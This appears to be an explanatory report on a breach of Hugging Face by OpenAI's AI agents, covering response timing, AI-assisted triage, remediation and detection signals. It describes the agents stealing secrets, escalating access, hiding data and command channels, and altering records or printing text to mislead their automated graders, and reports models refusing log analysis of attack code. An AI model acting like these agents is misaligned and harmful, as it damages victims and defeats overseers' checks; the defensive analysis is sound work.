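Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions by a group of agents working in parallel. The group averaged one action every 22 seconds overall and one every 11 seconds on 11 July, when it took 7,677 actions.

Todyl's *How OpenAI's AI Models breached Hugging Face* estimates that an analyst needs about two minutes to check an event. Reviewing the actions of 11 July alone would then take 256 hours, or nearly 11 analysts working for 24 hours. Todyl sells security monitoring, and its estimate overstates the work. Hugging Face recovered much of the action log from the agents' outside base during its response, so its analysts never had a queue of 17,600 alerts. They also didn't need to check every action to detect the break-in.

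The intervals between the important steps are a better guide. The agents had secrets from a Hugging Face machine for 11.5 hours before they ran their first command on one. They then needed almost 13 hours to gain high-level access to several clusters. They took a key to the private network on the evening of 11 July but did not use it to connect an outside machine until nearly 27 hours later. Someone paged at any of these points could have prevented much of what followed.

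OpenAI's responders had less time on 19 July. Two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, the agents were reading 956 secrets from a cloud store, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. About an hour later they had full control of the machine running the package server. The responders used the time they had to investigate, and began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert. Rapid7, a security company, warns that many response procedures assume there is time between the stages of an attack.

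A human team can therefore keep up with an agent that has to explore an unfamiliar network, as long as an alert reaches the team promptly. The team can't stop a theft as fast as the one in the 86-second breach, whether a person or an agent carries it out.

### Can AI read the alerts?

A language model can read alerts much faster than a person, but false alarms remain a problem. At the operations centre that received at least 24,000 alerts a day, a model that wrongly passed on only 1% of them would send staff at least 240 false alerts a day. A stricter threshold would reduce that number but might also filter out an alert about a real intrusion.

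OpenAI's evidence comes from applying newer monitors to old records. These monitors read a model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes while it works. OpenAI says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In preliminary tests, a separate reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it examined.

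These results are encouraging, but OpenAI knew what had happened when it ran the checks, and its report gives no false alarm rates. Victims can't normally read an attacker's chain of thought, so this kind of monitoring can help a company control its own agents, but it would not have helped Hugging Face detect them.

The evidence for using AI to investigate an intrusion is stronger. Hugging Face used language models to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from distractions, which it says took hours instead of the usual days. The agents had split, compressed and scrambled much of their data, so a simple search of the logs found only 25% of the stolen secrets. Investigators working with a model recovered the scrambling method and its key, which made the rest readable. Replacing only the credentials found by the simple search would have left three-quarters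 of the stolen ones in use.

Hugging Face first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models for this work, but they refused much of it because the logs were full of attack code. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to an outside provider. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before an incident.

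If a model sorts alerts by reading an intruder's commands, the intruder could write text in them to mislead it. OpenAI found that its agents had sometimes printed text designed to mislead the automated graders of their exercises. A model that sorts alerts should therefore not be able to close a serious one on its own.

### What the companies changed

Hugging Face fixed the flaws in its data processing, rebuilt the compromised clusters and replaced credentials, even for clusters the agents had not directly accessed. It gave each cluster its own credentials and stopped containers from reaching the metadata service. A serious alert now pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. Hugging Face also added a check for access tokens used from unexpected places, which could detect a stolen token even without a record of the theft.

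OpenAI shut down the internal model and related models, and restricted access to their weights. It is reducing outbound access from its research clusters, running risky code in separate virtual machines and adding sensors to the machines that host them. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers.

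Pausing the test half an hour after the alert on 19 July would have stopped it more than two hours before the agents began reading the 956 secrets. But responders first had to work out which test was responsible, because the alert listed only the package server's identities. The rule might not have helped on 27 June, when responders knew which test was behind the port scan and did not think it needed stopping. They might therefore have classed the alert as harmless.

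### Should software isolate the machine by itself?

Automatic isolation removes the delay of waiting for a person, but it also stops legitimate work whenever the alarm is false. Let p be the share of alerts that are real, C the cost of a wrong stop, and L the extra loss that an immediate stop prevents compared with waiting for a person. Stopping automatically is worthwhile on average if p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means:

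p > C ÷ (C + L)

The training cluster from the previous section costs $1,536 an hour and saves a checkpoint every four hours. Suppose an immediate stop would prevent a $200,000 loss. For comparison, suppose a live service loses $100,000 for every hour it is offline.

| Automatic action | Cost if the alarm is false | Share of alerts that must be real |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the training run for 30 minutes | $768 | 0.4% |
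| End the run and restart from the last checkpoint | About $3,100 on average | 1.5% |
| Take the live service offline for 30 minutes | $50,000 | 20% |

The earlier rule combined a package installation, a metadata call and a new destination, and about 15% of its alerts were real. That rate would justify pausing or even ending the training run, but not taking the service offline. A rule that alerted on every package installation, with one real alert in 5,000, would justify none of these actions.

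The figures are invented, and the actual disruption from a wrong stop varies widely. Some training programs fail if one machine stops answering the others, so a pause might be as disruptive as a restart. For a live service, automatically blocking connections to unapproved destinations would usually be a better response, because a gateway could keep answering most requests while somebody investigated. An attacker might also set off the alarm on purpose to take the service down.

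If Hugging Face had automatically cut off the first compromised worker late on 11 July, the agents could still have used the stolen network key from their outside base the next day. An automatic response therefore has to cancel credentials too. Cancelling a shared credential by mistake could interrupt every service that uses it. Giving each cluster its own credentials makes automatic cancellation safer and also limits the damage from a theft.

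### Signs of an AI intruder

Most of the agents' actions failed, according to Hugging Face, and some of those failures would have left records. For example, Kubernetes refused one agent's attempts to list a cluster's secrets. A dataset worker has little reason to make such requests, so repeated refusals of a worker's requests are a useful signal. JADEPUFFER corrected a failed login within 31 seconds, which suggests that defenders could also look for a series of different, sensible fixes that arrive faster than a person could write them.

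The agents' caution could also expose them. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's reconstruction, told Forlini that the agents made every destructive request to the cloud provider as a dry run, which tests a request without carrying it out. Administrators use dry runs too, but a data-processing program seldom would.

Explanatory comments in a script are weaker evidence that the intruder is an AI agent. The scripts in Microsoft's three cases had the kind of comments that AI coding tools write, but a human attacker can use such a tool to write a script and then run it by hand. Comments are also easy to remove or hide. At Hugging Face, the agents used compression and scrambling that would have hidden any comments from a simple search.

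Even connections at regular intervals were less useful for detection than usual. A control script on each compromised worker checked for new commands every five seconds. But it fetched them from a public dataset on Hugging Face itself, so the destination looked normal. Other traffic went through well-known public services, which a blocklist would probably have allowed.

Todyl argues that the number of actions made detection possible and that the next agent may be quieter. An operator could tell an agent to slow down. The agents took about 12,700 actions from 11 to 13 July. At one every ten minutes, the same actions would have taken 88 days, and a rule that counted requests per hour might have missed them. But a slower attacker has to steal temporary credentials again when they expire, and defenders have longer to notice the intrusion.

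The July agents may also be a poor guide to how an agent would behave if its operator wanted it to stay hidden. OpenAI found that they sometimes tried to erase or alter records of their work, but their target was the automated grading, and there was little evidence that they were trying to deceive human reviewers.

Signs of actions an intruder has to take should stay useful longer than signs of speed or style. Even a careful agent still has to read secrets, use them and move to other machines. Elastic, which sells detection software, says its rules already look for the kinds of behaviour seen at Hugging Face. Elastic matched the rules to the attack afterwards, so this doesn't show that they would have raised an alert at the time or how many false alerts they would have produced.

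Planted credentials may be particularly effective against AI agents. Agents can often recognise a decoy server from its replies, but a well-made planted key gives them less to examine, and the surest way to find out whether a key works is to use it. OpenAI's agents found 14 user keys and tested them before sharing them, so a planted key among them would have raised an alert at the first test. OpenAI is adding similar traps to its research environment.
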